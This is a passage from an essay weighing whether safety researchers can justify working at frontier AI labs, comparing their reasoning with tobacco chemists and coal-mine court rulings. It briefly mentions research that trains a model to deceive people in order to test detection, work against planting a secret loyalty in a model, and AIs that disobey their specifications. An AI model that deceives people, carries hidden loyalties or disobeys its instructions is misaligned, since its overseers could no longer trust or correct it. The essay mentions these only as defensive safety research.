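Van der Breggen (2020) quotes a warning from Govier's textbook on argument that nobody should condone two similar wrongs "in the name of preserving consistency". This settles which verdict to change only when one of the practices is known to be wrong. Here the person has conflicting verdicts on the two practices and might reasonably change either.

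She can reasonably change her mind about the chemist when she has learned something about him. She may realise that she had rejected his argument because she disliked tobacco companies, and had never asked what he does. If she finds out that his company has adopted his designs, that they save many lives, and that they do not attract new smokers, her new verdict would be sound even if no AI lab had offered her a job.

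Saying "fine, the chemist may work there too" is an evasion when her only new reason is that she wants the job. Saying it has no effect on her, since she will probably never meet him, whereas turning down the lab could mean giving up a career. She has dropped her disinterested view of the chemist to protect a view of her own case in which she has a stake.

She can test whether she really accepts the chemist's argument by considering what else it would commit her to. Bennett observed that a person's judgements have to fit with one another, and that keeping one may force her to keep others she does not want. If the chemist may stay because he intends to reduce the harm, then perhaps so may a safety researcher at the lab she considers most reckless, or a scientist trying to make a nerve gas less lethal. She should also be willing to defend the chemist to people who have lost relatives to smoking.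 If she balks at any of this and cannot say why, she has not really accepted his argument. She might then conclude that she does not know whether either argument is any good, in which case she should not rely on hers in deciding about the job.

Even if she sincerely accepts the chemist's argument, she has not shown that her own work will make AI safer. Accepting it removes an inconsistency, but she needs separate evidence for her premises.

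### "You do it too"

People sometimes confuse the symmetry test with a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), which rejects an argument because the person making it doesn't live by it. In *Pursuing Reason*, Govier (2026) gives the example of an overweight doctor who advises a patient to lose weight. The patient is tempted to dismiss the advice because of the doctor's own weight, but her weight doesn't weaken the medical evidence about heart disease and diabetes that supports it. Govier considers the tu quoque a distraction. When critics attack a climate scientist for flying to a conference, they stop discussing whether anyone should build more airports.

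Suppose an AI safety researcher tells the chemist to resign because his cleaner cigarettes will only encourage people to keep smoking. He answers, "You work for a company that might kill everyone." If he means that this lets him ignore her argument, he is committing a tu quoque, because her job has no bearing on why people smoke. If he is asking why her argument does not also apply to her own work, he is using a symmetry test. The difference is clear if she agrees and says she will resign too, because she is then consistent but he still has to answer her argument about cigarettes.

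The chemist's remark could be important even if it doesn't defend him. Govier discusses the same pattern in international law, where people accused of war crimes reply that their accusers have committed war crimes too. This reply doesn't show that the accused are innocent, but it raises a fair question about whom the courts punish.

The test also differs from rejecting an argument because of its source, since the tester changes the speaker to see whether the argument holds up without her. This is harder than usual with the insider argument because "I will make it safer" is a prediction about the speaker, so her skills and record are evidence for or against it. To separate this evidence from her personal appeal, the tester can imagine a stranger making the case on her behalf. Her history of finding serious flaws in models would still count in her favour, but her charm and obvious sincerity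 would count for much less.

Govier allows that an arguer's moral credibility affects the strength of her argument in one situation, when listeners have to accept a premise on her word alone and have good reason to doubt her judgement. Insiders often ask for this kind of trust. A researcher may say that managers listen to her in private, or that her confidential work delayed a release. Outsiders cannot check these claims, so they are entitled to ask how reliable her judgement has been and whether she has exaggerated before. They should ask the chemist the same questions when he describes unpublished tests at the cigarette company.

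## How safety researchers inside AI labs defend their choice, and how their critics reply

When Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025, he published the main objections to his decision with an answer to each, which gave outsiders a good deal to check. He added that he was not sure the decision was right. Other insiders have defended similar choices, while some of their colleagues have resigned.

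### Good work at a harmful company

Carlsmith puts the risk to humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he could work out himself relies on either luck or weaker AIs solving the problem quickly. This is partly why he thinks only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it.

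These are objections to companies, and Carlsmith judges the company and the job separately. To judge Anthropic, he imagines the AI industry with and without it, and feels worse about the version without it. He warns that this comparison should also include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. To judge a job, he starts from the rule of thumb that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. He thinks a particular person's work can be an exception if it does enough good.

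He also makes this exception for safety staff at institutions he thinks are worse than Anthropic. His defence therefore passes the symmetry test when a rival replaces Anthropic, at least for people he knows. He doesn't name the institutions, and a stranger at the lab he trusts least would be a harder case.

Carlsmith's principle isn't specific to AI, though he does not discuss tobacco. If good work can outweigh the harm of supporting a bad employer, then a chemist whose designs would save many smokers' lives may work for a cigarette company. For anyone who accepts that conclusion, the defence also passes an industry swap. Whether it justifies a particular job then depends on how much good that job does.

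Carlsmith helps write the specification of how Claude should behave, and he raises a serious objection to this work himself. Most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their specifications, and a better specification might do little about those. He replies that an obedient AI with flawed instructions could also cause a catastrophe, that what the instructions say may affect how well developers can get a model to follow them, and that his background suits him to the work.

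Carlsmith also expects to learn how AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from a distance. Another researcher, about to join a lab's safety team, argues similarly in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that people close to the work can better predict where it is going. This defence passes both swaps too easily, because anyone, including the chemist, can learn about a company by working there. What someone learns justifies the job only if they can put it to good use. Carlsmith does at least say he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants.

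### What an insider can do

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, made a more general case in an interview with Rob Wiblin that July. He thinks a company competing at the frontier is much better placed than others to reduce risk in three ways:

1. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy.
2. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to become more responsible themselves.
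3. It can tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see, at labs or elsewhere. In one, researchers train a model to deceive people, then test whether they can detect the deception. Another aims to stop anyone from planting a secret loyalty in a model during training. He says safety research used to be mostly theory and persuasion, but people working on projects like these can usually tell whether they have solved the problem.

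Karnofsky's first and third points pass a rival swap, since a researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could also invent a cheap safeguard or publish evidence of danger. His second point works only for a company that has earned a reputation for responsibility, so it depends on claims about the company. In an industry swap, the chemist could say she is developing a cheap filter that every cigarette maker could adopt. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument should also accept hers if the filter works. If they think it won't work, they should ask for evidence that the AI lab's safeguards work.

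Karnofsky draws a comparison with farm animal welfare. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and by his rough estimate they have kept at least half of the pledges. But the advocates worked from outside the companies, so the comparison is a good argument for looking for cheap improvements and a weaker one for joining a company to make them. Karnofsky does not claim that everyone should join a lab, and he thinks outside groups can do just as much good.

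Carlsmith is more cautious than Karnofsky about what a lab will do. He thinks companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and to support regulation, but he distrusts any argument for joining that relies on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business.

Joe Rogero gives a blanket "No" to software engineers who ask about joining frontier labs. His essay *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* appeared in June 2025 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Rogero is glad that labs have produced some landmark safety research, but he objects that they also use it to improve their products and to excuse building more powerful models. He doubts that a new recruit could steer a company against its financial incentives. He also doubts that a recruit could do much as a whistleblower, because labs keep their most sensitive information for senior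 staff, whistleblowers usually get only one chance, and the danger may never be obvious enough at any one moment to convince the public.

He also disputes the claim that a safety-minded engineer is better than whoever would otherwise get the job. He thinks the claim holds only if the engineer will not be much better than the replacement at making models powerful, the engineer's work will make models safer, and working on policy instead is hopeless. He grants that the first may be true, doubts the second, and calls the third an "unforced error". Rogero's position passes a rival swap because he gives applicants to every lab the same answer. 80,000 Hours has become more worried about frontier labs since it first advised people on working for them, but it still says "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person.

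One reader accused Rogero of selective fatalism, arguing that if the labs have even a 20% chance of making superintelligence safe, a person who raised it to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. Another commenter accepted those numbers for the sake of argument and asked how much that person might set back everyone else. If researchers at nonprofits would have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time, the insider's work would cancel its own benefit by speeding up AI development and lowering their chance by just 0.0025 percentage points.

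The commenter did not show the calculation, but the figure is right if success by either group would be enough and their chances are independent:

- The insider's contribution matters only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time. It adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 percentage points to the overall chance of success.
- The harm to the nonprofits matters only if the labs fail, which happens 80% of the time. It subtracts 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 points.

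If the nonprofits had only a 20% chance, the insider could lower that chance by 0.01 points, four times as much, before she did net harm. So people who trust outside research should be much more reluctant to join a lab. Someone replying in the same discussion complained that critics of lab work present their advice as common sense when it depends on a controversial belief that nonprofits can succeed where the labs will fail.

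Some people defend even safety jobs with no influence. In another forum discussion, a commenter suggested that engineers who build more capable models might take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with a worried colleague. That is probably true at any lab, so the defence applies equally to a rival lab. But hardly anyone would accept the same defence from a chemist at a cigarette company who had lunch with its marketing department.

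### Would the race go on without them?

Many critics see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer to slow down but fears being overtaken. Karnofsky agrees that joining such a race would be wrong, for the same reason that littering is wrong. But he thinks too many people building AI do not believe in the risks, or do not care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off overall. Carlsmith similarly argues that some companies would charge ahead whatever Anthropic did.

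Under a rival swap, a researcher at Anthropic can say that OpenAI would race on regardless, and a researcher at OpenAI can say the same of Anthropic, but each may be wrong about the other. If both companies would slow down together but neither believes the other would, they are in the situation that Karnofsky says does not exist.

Since Karnofsky's interview, more people inside the labs have said they want to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That autumn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke to the UN Security Council about the need to slow down. In his letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that the heads of OpenAI and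 Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his, but complains that they do not act like people who believe they have a choice. Karnofsky could reply that speeches are easy to give and that a few determined companies are enough to keep a race going. Still, at least part of the problem now looks like one of coordination.

This defence does worse under the industry swap. A cigarette chemist can say with complete confidence that other companies will go on selling cigarettes if hers stops. If that doesn't excuse her, the same reason alone cannot excuse an AI researcher.

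Two researchers who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 shared their colleagues' fears. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would be as careful.

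Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of misconduct than the headlines might suggest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", so he was relying on a forecast, as were the insiders he criticised.

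Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him about the danger and stayed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Carlsmith had said he thinks Hubinger is right to work there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The other, Samuel Marks, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

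Coxon and Hubinger could both be right about what to do. The insider argument is much weaker for someone whose research makes models more powerful than for someone who runs safety research.

Joe Benton is a better comparison, because he worked on Anthropic's safety team and Hubinger had been his manager. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma his colleagues feel they face. If they leave, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR, which independently assesses risks from AI systems. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what those companies are doing. He points out that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could currently face antitrust liability, which a safety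 researcher inside a lab can do little about.

Benton does not tell his former colleagues to resign. He may be more useful at METR even if he was hard to replace at Anthropic, so premise 3 of the insider argument was not a sufficient reason for him to stay at Anthropic.

### Can insiders trust their own reasons?

Bengio tells safety researchers inside AI labs to resign, though he says he is not judging those who stay. He admits he spent years playing down warnings from colleagues because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he could not continue it after ChatGPT came out.

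He also concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on doing their own work as safely as they could.

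Bengio's history gives insiders good reason to examine their motives, but it does not show that they are wrong. He used to believe the danger was far away, whereas Carlsmith and Hubinger believe it is close and very large. If they are fooling themselves, it is probably about how much good their work does.

Bengio also has an interest in the matter. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells lab employees that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He rejects each company's claim that it alone can be trusted with powerful AI, yet he describes his own organisation as on a more certain path. If the head of a frontier lab wrote a letter urging people to leave its rivals and join a safer project, Bengio would want to know why they should believe the letter.

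He does point out that LawZero has no shareholders, a difference that outsiders can check. In an interview with Fortune (2026) that January, he also said its board was meant to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination". These are better answers than an appeal to good intentions, although OpenAI also started as a nonprofit.

Some insiders have taken precautions against their own bias. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. Before he joined, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval for public writing only when it was about his work there. He also intends to keep in touch with people who hold different views about AI. However, if he leaves, he expects the most likely reason to be that he can do better work elsewhere, not that he has come to think the job is wrong.

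Karnofsky openly acknowledges that his marriage to Anthropic's president gives him a large financial stake in the company, a conflict of interest he cannot remove. He says he took the job partly because nobody would have regarded him as neutral at a nonprofit either. That is a fair point, and it explains why he had little independence to lose by joining. But the husband of a tobacco company's president could say the same, so it doesn't show that Anthropic deserves his help.

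Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it isn't evidence for his forecasts.

In *Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?*, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan discuss a stricter precaution. They argued randomly assigned sides and warned readers that these were not necessarily their own views. Pace, assigned to defend lab work, suggested that a new employee could appoint three outsiders to review the job every quarter and promise to resign if two of them said to. The employee could also publish in advance a list of things the company must not do. Chan doubted that many people would make or keep such promises, but both thought the idea was worth testing.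 It would address much of Bengio's worry, because people with no stake in the job would decide whether the employee should stay.

### The atom bomb and the Nazi official

Pace's main example was the Manhattan Project, where some people worked on making the atom bomb's engineering safer. He thought they had good reason to expect results because they could explain how their work would reduce the danger. He argued that someone who can explain their work at an AI lab just as concretely may join even if the chance of preventing catastrophe is only 10%. That defence passes both swaps as stated, since you can ask anyone in any industry for the same kind of explanation. Chan answered that few people who join labs have such an explanation.

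A commenter used the atomic bomb to defend helping the more careful side in a race. Many of the scientists who built it joined the project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The commenter acknowledged that Germany was nowhere close, but the scientists did not know that, and the commenter would have joined them. The example suggests that premise 1 can be reasonable to believe in an emergency. It also shows that well-informed people can be badly wrong about what a rival is doing.

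Chan compared lab employees to officials who joined the Nazis because they thought it was "better me in charge than a real Nazi". Pace was not convinced that many officials had reasoned this way. He guessed that most had avoided thinking about it or told themselves they were providing for their families. He thought people at AI labs were more likely to believe that their own goodness makes them the right people to build a dangerous machine. Neither offered evidence about what Nazi officials believed. Even if Chan was right about them, the comparison shows only that people can use the argument to excuse terrible work, which a defender of lab work can admit.

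Pace used the Nazi comparison to argue that the number of internal opponents matters. A few opponents inside a bad organisation might do some good. But if half of all Nazis had been opponents of Nazism who stayed to oppose it from within, they would have supplied half the regime's staff. Pace suggested that people who oppose an organisation should make sure they never provide as much as 5% of its resources.

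The insider argument might be sound for each of a hundred researchers considered alone and still have bad results if all of them act on it. A swap can miss this problem because it changes one speaker at a time. Carlsmith discusses a similar worry, that Anthropic is already taking too much of the AI safety field's talent. He calls it a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" by adding to it.

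By the end, Pace and Chan agreed that joining a lab could be right in principle but rarely was in practice, and that money and status draw in more people than ethics would justify. Chan guessed, without giving a count to support it, that fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined labs citing safety fitted any of the exceptions Pace described.

### Worse effects, better character

In a forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable argued that working at an AI lab is less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more damage. On this view, people's character depends on what they think they are doing, and most lab staff do not expect their work to end in disaster.

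A critic called this special pleading, arguing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. The critic thought tobacco workers seemed worse only because society had spent decades condemning their industry.

The employee conceded that someone who shared the critic's beliefs about AI and took a typical lab job anyway would show worse character than a tobacco worker. But the employee stood by the general principle and applied it to people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, whom the employee did not consider unusually evil. The defence passes an industry swap if it also covers a cigarette chemist who sincerely doubts that smoking kills. Few chemists could sincerely doubt that today, which may be why tobacco work looks worse.

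Carlsmith and Hubinger can't use this excuse, because they do see the danger. It also does little for the employee, who put the chance that their own work was a horrible mistake at around 25%. The employee defended that work as reducing the overall risk of catastrophe, but thought the same kind of work at other AI labs was probably quite bad for the world. As stated, that defence fails a rival swap. To repair it, the employee would have to say what makes Anthropic different.

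## Which differences count and which are special pleading

The employee could say that Anthropic's safety staff have the power to delay a release, or that good people run the company. An outsider can check whether the staff have that power, but not whether the people are good.

A difference between two cases can fairly break the symmetry if it meets four conditions:

1. The speaker can state it without naming herself or her employer.
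2. A sceptic could check it.
3. She would grant the same exemption to a rival who had it.
4. Adding it to a third case, or removing it from one, changes her verdict.

### Why a difference has to meet all four

The ban on names comes from Hare, and without it the test could never detect a double standard. People can get round the ban with a description that fits only one company, such as "a lab founded in 2021 by people who had just left OpenAI", which identifies Anthropic without naming it. The ban still allows most personal reasons, because they can be put in general terms. A researcher who promised her team that she would stay until a model was finished can say that people should keep such promises, as long as she would say the same to a chemist who had made a similar promise to his team.

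The difference has to be checkable because the person offering it usually wants the job and may describe her lab as she would like it to be. Insiders have some reason to resent this condition, since a safety team's best work may be confidential. A difference that a sceptic cannot check may still be real, but it gives other people little reason to change their minds, and the insider should trust it less than if she had no stake in it. Forecasts are even harder to check, since nobody can tell today whether a manager will listen next year. She can at least say in advance what would prove her wrong, such as the company releasing two models over her team's written objections.

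Asking whether she would exempt a rival on the same grounds shows whether she means what she says. Suppose she approves of her own lab because it publishes long safety reports, and then a competitor publishes longer ones. If she dismisses those as public relations, the reports were probably never her reason. She might fairly reply that the competitor also punishes staff who raise concerns, because one feature can cancel the value of another, as Dancy argued. But that is a new difference, and it has to meet the same conditions. Some features, such as being ahead in the race, can belong to only one company at a time, so for those she has to imagine the two labs changing places.

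A difference can be true, public and sincerely offered and still have nothing to do with the verdict. The third case tests for this. When the tester imagined a lab that made only entertainment, she found that the benefits of AI had not influenced her verdict. A particularist will object that a feature that does nothing in an imagined case may still matter in the real one, where it combines with something else. That is a fair objection to relying on a single case, but a tester who tries the feature in several different cases and finds that her verdict never changes has much better grounds for dropping it.

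A difference that meets the conditions is relevant, but it may count against the insider. The table sorts nine differences that people offer, or might offer, when they defend work at an AI lab. Differences between AI and tobacco or weapons bear on an industry swap, and differences between labs bear on a rival swap.

| Difference | AI from tobacco or weapons? | One lab from another? | Effect on the insider argument |
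|---|---|---|---|
| The product has large benefits | From tobacco, and partly from weapons | No | Helps a little |
| The possible harm is far larger | From tobacco, but not clearly from nuclear weapons | No | Can help or hurt |
| The people at risk have consented | From tobacco | Hardly | Hurts, because they have not |
| The work needs access found only inside | No | Sometimes | Helps some projects |
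| Managers adopt what insiders propose | If the records differ | If the records differ | Helps most |
| Insiders may speak and leave freely | From secret weapons work | If the rules differ | Makes other claims easier to check |
| Our intentions are better | No | No | None |
| I am unusually talented | No | No | Helps one applicant more than another |
| Someone else will do it anyway | Not by itself | No | Little without evidence |

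### Benefits, harm and consent

The benefits of AI distinguish it from tobacco. They distinguish it less clearly from weapons, because some people credit nuclear deterrence with preventing a world war. Frontier labs all make much the same product, so its benefits can't justify approving of one lab and condemning another.

The benefits of AI matter mainly because they affect what an insider should aim for. Most people who hate smoking want the tobacco industry to disappear, and a chemist who makes cigarettes look respectable may make that less likely. People who want the benefits of AI need someone to work out how to build it safely, and an insider's research may contribute to that even if the insider thinks the labs should slow down.

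The benefits of a technology do not justify every project that would supply more of it. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, a 2019 case in New South Wales, a mining company defended a proposed mine by arguing that the world needs steel and that most steelmaking needs coking coal. The judge accepted that steelmakers would continue to want the coal, but found that existing and approved Australian mines could supply it, so the demand for steel did not justify opening another. A lab that points to the medical uses of AI should likewise explain why doctors need a more powerful model than the ones they already have.

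Defenders and critics of lab work both appeal to the size of the possible harm. A defender may say that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything a tobacco chemist could achieve, and a critic may say that even a tiny increase is worse than anything the chemist could do. Both are right, but the size of the harm affects only how much a researcher's decision matters, not whether her work does more good than harm. Suppose her safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two in a million, while her contribution to faster AI development raises it by one in a million. On average, she saves 8,000 lives if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and eight lives if it would kill eight million. If the two effects were reversed, her work would cause the same number of deaths on average.

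A larger harm also doesn't make it easier to override a moral rule if the rule depends on the ratio of benefits to harms. In the favourable version of the example, that ratio is two to one however many people are at risk, which is at the bottom of the range 80,000 Hours suggested for harms that are only side effects.

The size of the possible harm affects how careful an AI researcher should be with her estimates. Researchers found out what cigarettes do by studying people who smoked them, and companies and governments had time to respond. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. She therefore has more reason than a tobacco chemist to worry that she has overestimated her safety work or underestimated how much she speeds things up. A nuclear weapons designer has much the same reason to worry.

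Differences in consent make AI labs harder to defend. Adults who smoke have at least seen the warnings, though the tobacco industry can't claim much credit for their consent, since many became addicted in their teens and the people who breathe their smoke may have had no choice. But hardly anybody has agreed to the risk from superintelligence, and Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be able to impose it. Weapons fall in between, because voters can elect a government that builds them, but the people they are aimed at have no say.

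A safety researcher doesn't need people's permission to make them safer, but that argument doesn't cover anything she does to bring the danger closer. A public hearing can partly make up for a lack of consent. In Queensland, objectors can contest a proposed coal mine in court before the government makes its final decision. If one AI lab accepted a similar process and its rival refused, that would be a real difference between them.

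### Access, influence and freedom

Insiders often say that their work needs models and computing power they couldn't get elsewhere. Whether this is true depends more on the project than on the industry. A chemist can buy cigarettes and measure the smoke in a university laboratory, but has to work with the company to change the recipe. An AI researcher can study deception in models that anyone can download, but has to work with a lab to stop thieves from stealing its best model.

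A useful third case is a university post with the same equipment. If a researcher would prefer that post, access was an important part of her reason for joining the lab, and she should check that her project requires it. The need for access does not separate AI from weapons, because an engineer can't fit a safety device to a warhead from outside either. Access is also a weaker reason to join a lab that shares more with outside researchers, even though sharing makes the lab look better as a company.

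Access achieves little if managers ignore what insiders find. Whether managers adopt insiders' proposals is probably the best of the nine differences, because premise 2 of the insider argument depends on it and it would change most people's verdict on the chemist.

Good evidence for this is harder to find than insiders sometimes suggest. A company will adopt safety work that also helps sell its product, so a better test is whether it adopts proposals that cost it money or slow it down. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about successes than failures. Ten adopted proposals would be impressive if the safety team had made twelve, but dismal if it had made two hundred.

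The freedom to speak and leave doesn't make a product safer by itself, but it resembles what Dancy called a condition that allows something else to be a reason. If insiders can publish bad news, outsiders can put more trust in the good news. If insiders can afford to resign, a mistaken decision to join does less damage. A sceptic can check much of this by reading contracts, which may say whether an employee needs approval to publish or loses money if she criticises the company after leaving. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic about his public writing is a small piece of evidence of this kind.

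She should also ask what happened to people who used their freedom, since a generous policy means little if everyone is afraid to rely on it. This difference in freedom can distinguish two labs with different rules, and it distinguishes an open AI lab from a weapons laboratory whose staff could go to prison for describing their work. It would also distinguish two cigarette companies, and anyone who uses it to defend an AI lab should be willing to say so.

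### Good people and talented people

"Our intentions are better" fails almost every condition. A sceptic can't check it, a rival can say it too, and it doesn't show that the work will succeed, since a kind chemist whose filters don't work saves nobody. Intentions do affect how much people deserve blame, as the Anthropic employee argued, but someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know what taking it will lead to.

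Claims of good intentions are more useful when there is a record to check them against. The Queenslander's *Court approves coalmine despite environmental concerns* (2026) quotes a barrister for Whitehaven Coal, who called the very large mine it wanted to open in Queensland the right project "by the right miner". Adam Beeson, a lawyer for the Australian Conservation Foundation, which opposed the mine, wrote that courts in New South Wales had convicted Whitehaven of a number of offences. Anyone can look up a conviction, whereas the judge had no way to observe the directors' intentions. An AI lab that wants its good intentions believed should point to occasions when it acted on them to its own disadvantage.

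Talent is different because it is real and other people can often see it. A researcher can show them the flaws she has found in models. Her talent sets her apart from other applicants, but it doesn't distinguish AI from tobacco or her lab from its rivals, since talented people work in all of them. It also makes a smaller difference than she may think. If she would remove ten serious flaws from a model and the next candidate would remove nine, her taking the job removes one extra flaw.

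Like the size of the harm, talent can count in either direction. Someone who is brilliant at making models behave well may also be brilliant at making them more useful, and the lab will probably want her to do both. The claim "I am unusually talented" supports the insider argument only if her talent for safety is more unusual than her talent for speeding up AI. She is engaging in special pleading if she leaves out her talent for speeding up AI, or if she would not accept the same claim from a gifted chemist.

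### "Someone else will do it anyway" in the coal courts

AI researchers, cigarette chemists and arms dealers can all say "someone else will do it anyway", so it can't justify approving of one and condemning the others. It might still be a good argument, but then it is good for all of them. Judges have had to decide whether it is, because coal companies use it to win approval for new mines. The companies call it market substitution, while some of their opponents call it the drug dealer's defence, a name that tests the argument by applying it to a different industry.

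Gloucester Resources, the company in the 2019 case, wanted to dig the Rocky Hill coal mine. Over its lifetime the mine would have added at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, nearly all of them from customers burning the coal. The company's economist, Brian Fisher, said that if Australia didn't supply the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that Australian mines meet some of the highest environmental standards in the world, so refusing this one might increase emissions.

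Brian Preston, chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, rejected both arguments. Coal experts for both sides agreed that other Australian mines could meet the demand, so he thought production was unlikely to move to dirtier mines abroad. He was not certain that India or Indonesia would approve new mines, since India already taxed coal and poorer countries might follow Australia's example if it rejected a mine. The company had also given him no evidence about prices, which would affect how much coal other mines could sell in place of Rocky Hill's.

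He relied on a 2017 American case for his point about prices. The US government had assumed that if it refused to lease land for coal mining, exactly as much coal would come from elsewhere. An appeal court called this irrational because it contradicts basic supply and demand. When a mine doesn't open, coal becomes slightly scarcer and its price rises, so other mines produce more and some buyers use less. If each 1% rise in price makes other mines produce 1.4% more and buyers purchase 0.6% less, the other mines replace 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.6), or 70%, of the missing coal, and nobody burns the remaining 30%.

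Preston's use of the evidence is open to criticism. He relied on the other Australian mines to show that steelmakers could manage without Rocky Hill. But if those mines sold the coal instead, customers would still burn it, and much of the pollution would happen anyway. That is also market substitution, by Australian mines instead of foreign ones. He was right that the company had not proved its case, but he also concluded that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions, without estimating how much. His decision did not depend on that conclusion, because he would have refused the mine for its effects on the landscape and the local community alone.

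He also had an objection that didn't depend on the coal market. If a mine's effect on the climate is unacceptable, he reasoned, it does not become acceptable because some other mine might have the same effect. People who judge actions by their results will say that he assumed what he needed to show, since whether an effect is acceptable may depend on what would happen otherwise. But a planning authority that accepted the excuse from one company would have to accept it from the next, and could end up refusing nobody. Similarly, when the Dutch government argued that the Netherlands could not solve climate change alone, an appeal court in The Hague answered in 2018 that every other country could say the same.

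Other courts have accepted the argument. The Land Court of Queensland hears objections to mines and advises the government on whether to approve them. In 2012 its president, Carmel MacDonald, agreed with the mining company Xstrata that if its mine didn't supply the coal, another would. Members of the court went on accepting the argument for years.

The Land Court of Queensland reached a different result in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022). President Fleur Kingham treated "perfect substitution" as a question of evidence, according to the law firm Carter Newell's summary, *Queensland Land Court Considers Scope 3 Emissions and Human Rights Impacts*. Another law firm's account, MinterEllison's *Land Court refuses thermal coal mine on climate change and human rights*, notes that the company failed to prove the claim, unlike miners in earlier cases. Kingham recommended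 against the mine. Under her approach, a company with better evidence might still win with the argument, whereas Preston thought it was no excuse for an unacceptable harm.

The evidence often depends on a forecast of what governments will do. Preston heard that one forecast of rising demand for coking coal had left out the policies needed to meet the world's climate targets. In the Whitehaven case, as Beeson recounts, the objectors argued that there would be a market for the company's coal only in a world with four degrees of warming. In effect, they were saying that anyone who argued "someone will sell it anyway" was assuming that climate policy would fail. AI labs that say someone will build superintelligence anyway make a similar assumption about attempts to restrain it. That forecast may be reasonable, but a lab that opposes restraint would be helping to make it come true.

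On 30 October 2026, Land Court member Nicholas Loos recommended approval for Whitehaven's mine. The Queenslander reports two conditions, a plan for managing mineral waste and surveys for endangered wildlife. Approval doesn't by itself mean that a court has accepted market substitution, since the court may decide that a mine's benefits outweigh its emissions. The Australian Conservation Foundation announced a challenge to the ruling in *ACF asks Queensland Supreme Court to review Winchester coal mine decision*, so the case may not be over.

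The argument for working from the inside could be stronger for an AI lab than for a coal mine. Coal's damage to the climate is roughly proportional to its emissions, so a refusal that prevents 30% of a mine's emissions prevents roughly 30% of its effect on the climate. A catastrophe from superintelligence might need only one developer, and if one lab dropped out, the others might cause the same catastrophe a little later. The lab would still have to show that it could do more good by continuing than by causing that delay. People who think safety research needs more time will value the delay highly.

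The coal rulings are about companies' projects, so they apply most directly to "better us than them". A safety researcher also promises to reduce the harm, and judges have been more open to such promises when they were definite. Gloucester Resources argued that emissions cuts elsewhere might offset its mine's emissions. Preston called this speculative because nobody had committed to any particular cut, but he contrasted it with a developer who commits to "specific and certain action", such as capturing carbon or planting trees.

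Later courts have also considered what a company will do about its emissions. The law firm Ashurst describes a 2025 ruling in which the Land Court recommended against expanding a mine but suggested that measures to reduce emissions could settle its concerns if they were better explained and supported. The minister granted the lease in February 2026. In October 2026, in a case about another mine extension, a majority of Australia's High Court found that planners had not properly considered conditions to limit emissions from burning the coal (Bulling, 2026, *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)*). None of the three questions before the court was about market substitution, and Law360 Australia's *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* reports that lawyers think the ruling's narrow legal basis could limit its influence.

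A researcher who says only that her presence will make AI safer offers roughly what Gloucester Resources offered. She would have a better case if she could name the dangers she will test for, and if the company had promised in writing what it will do when she finds one.

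## Whether one AI lab can claim to be more responsible than its rivals

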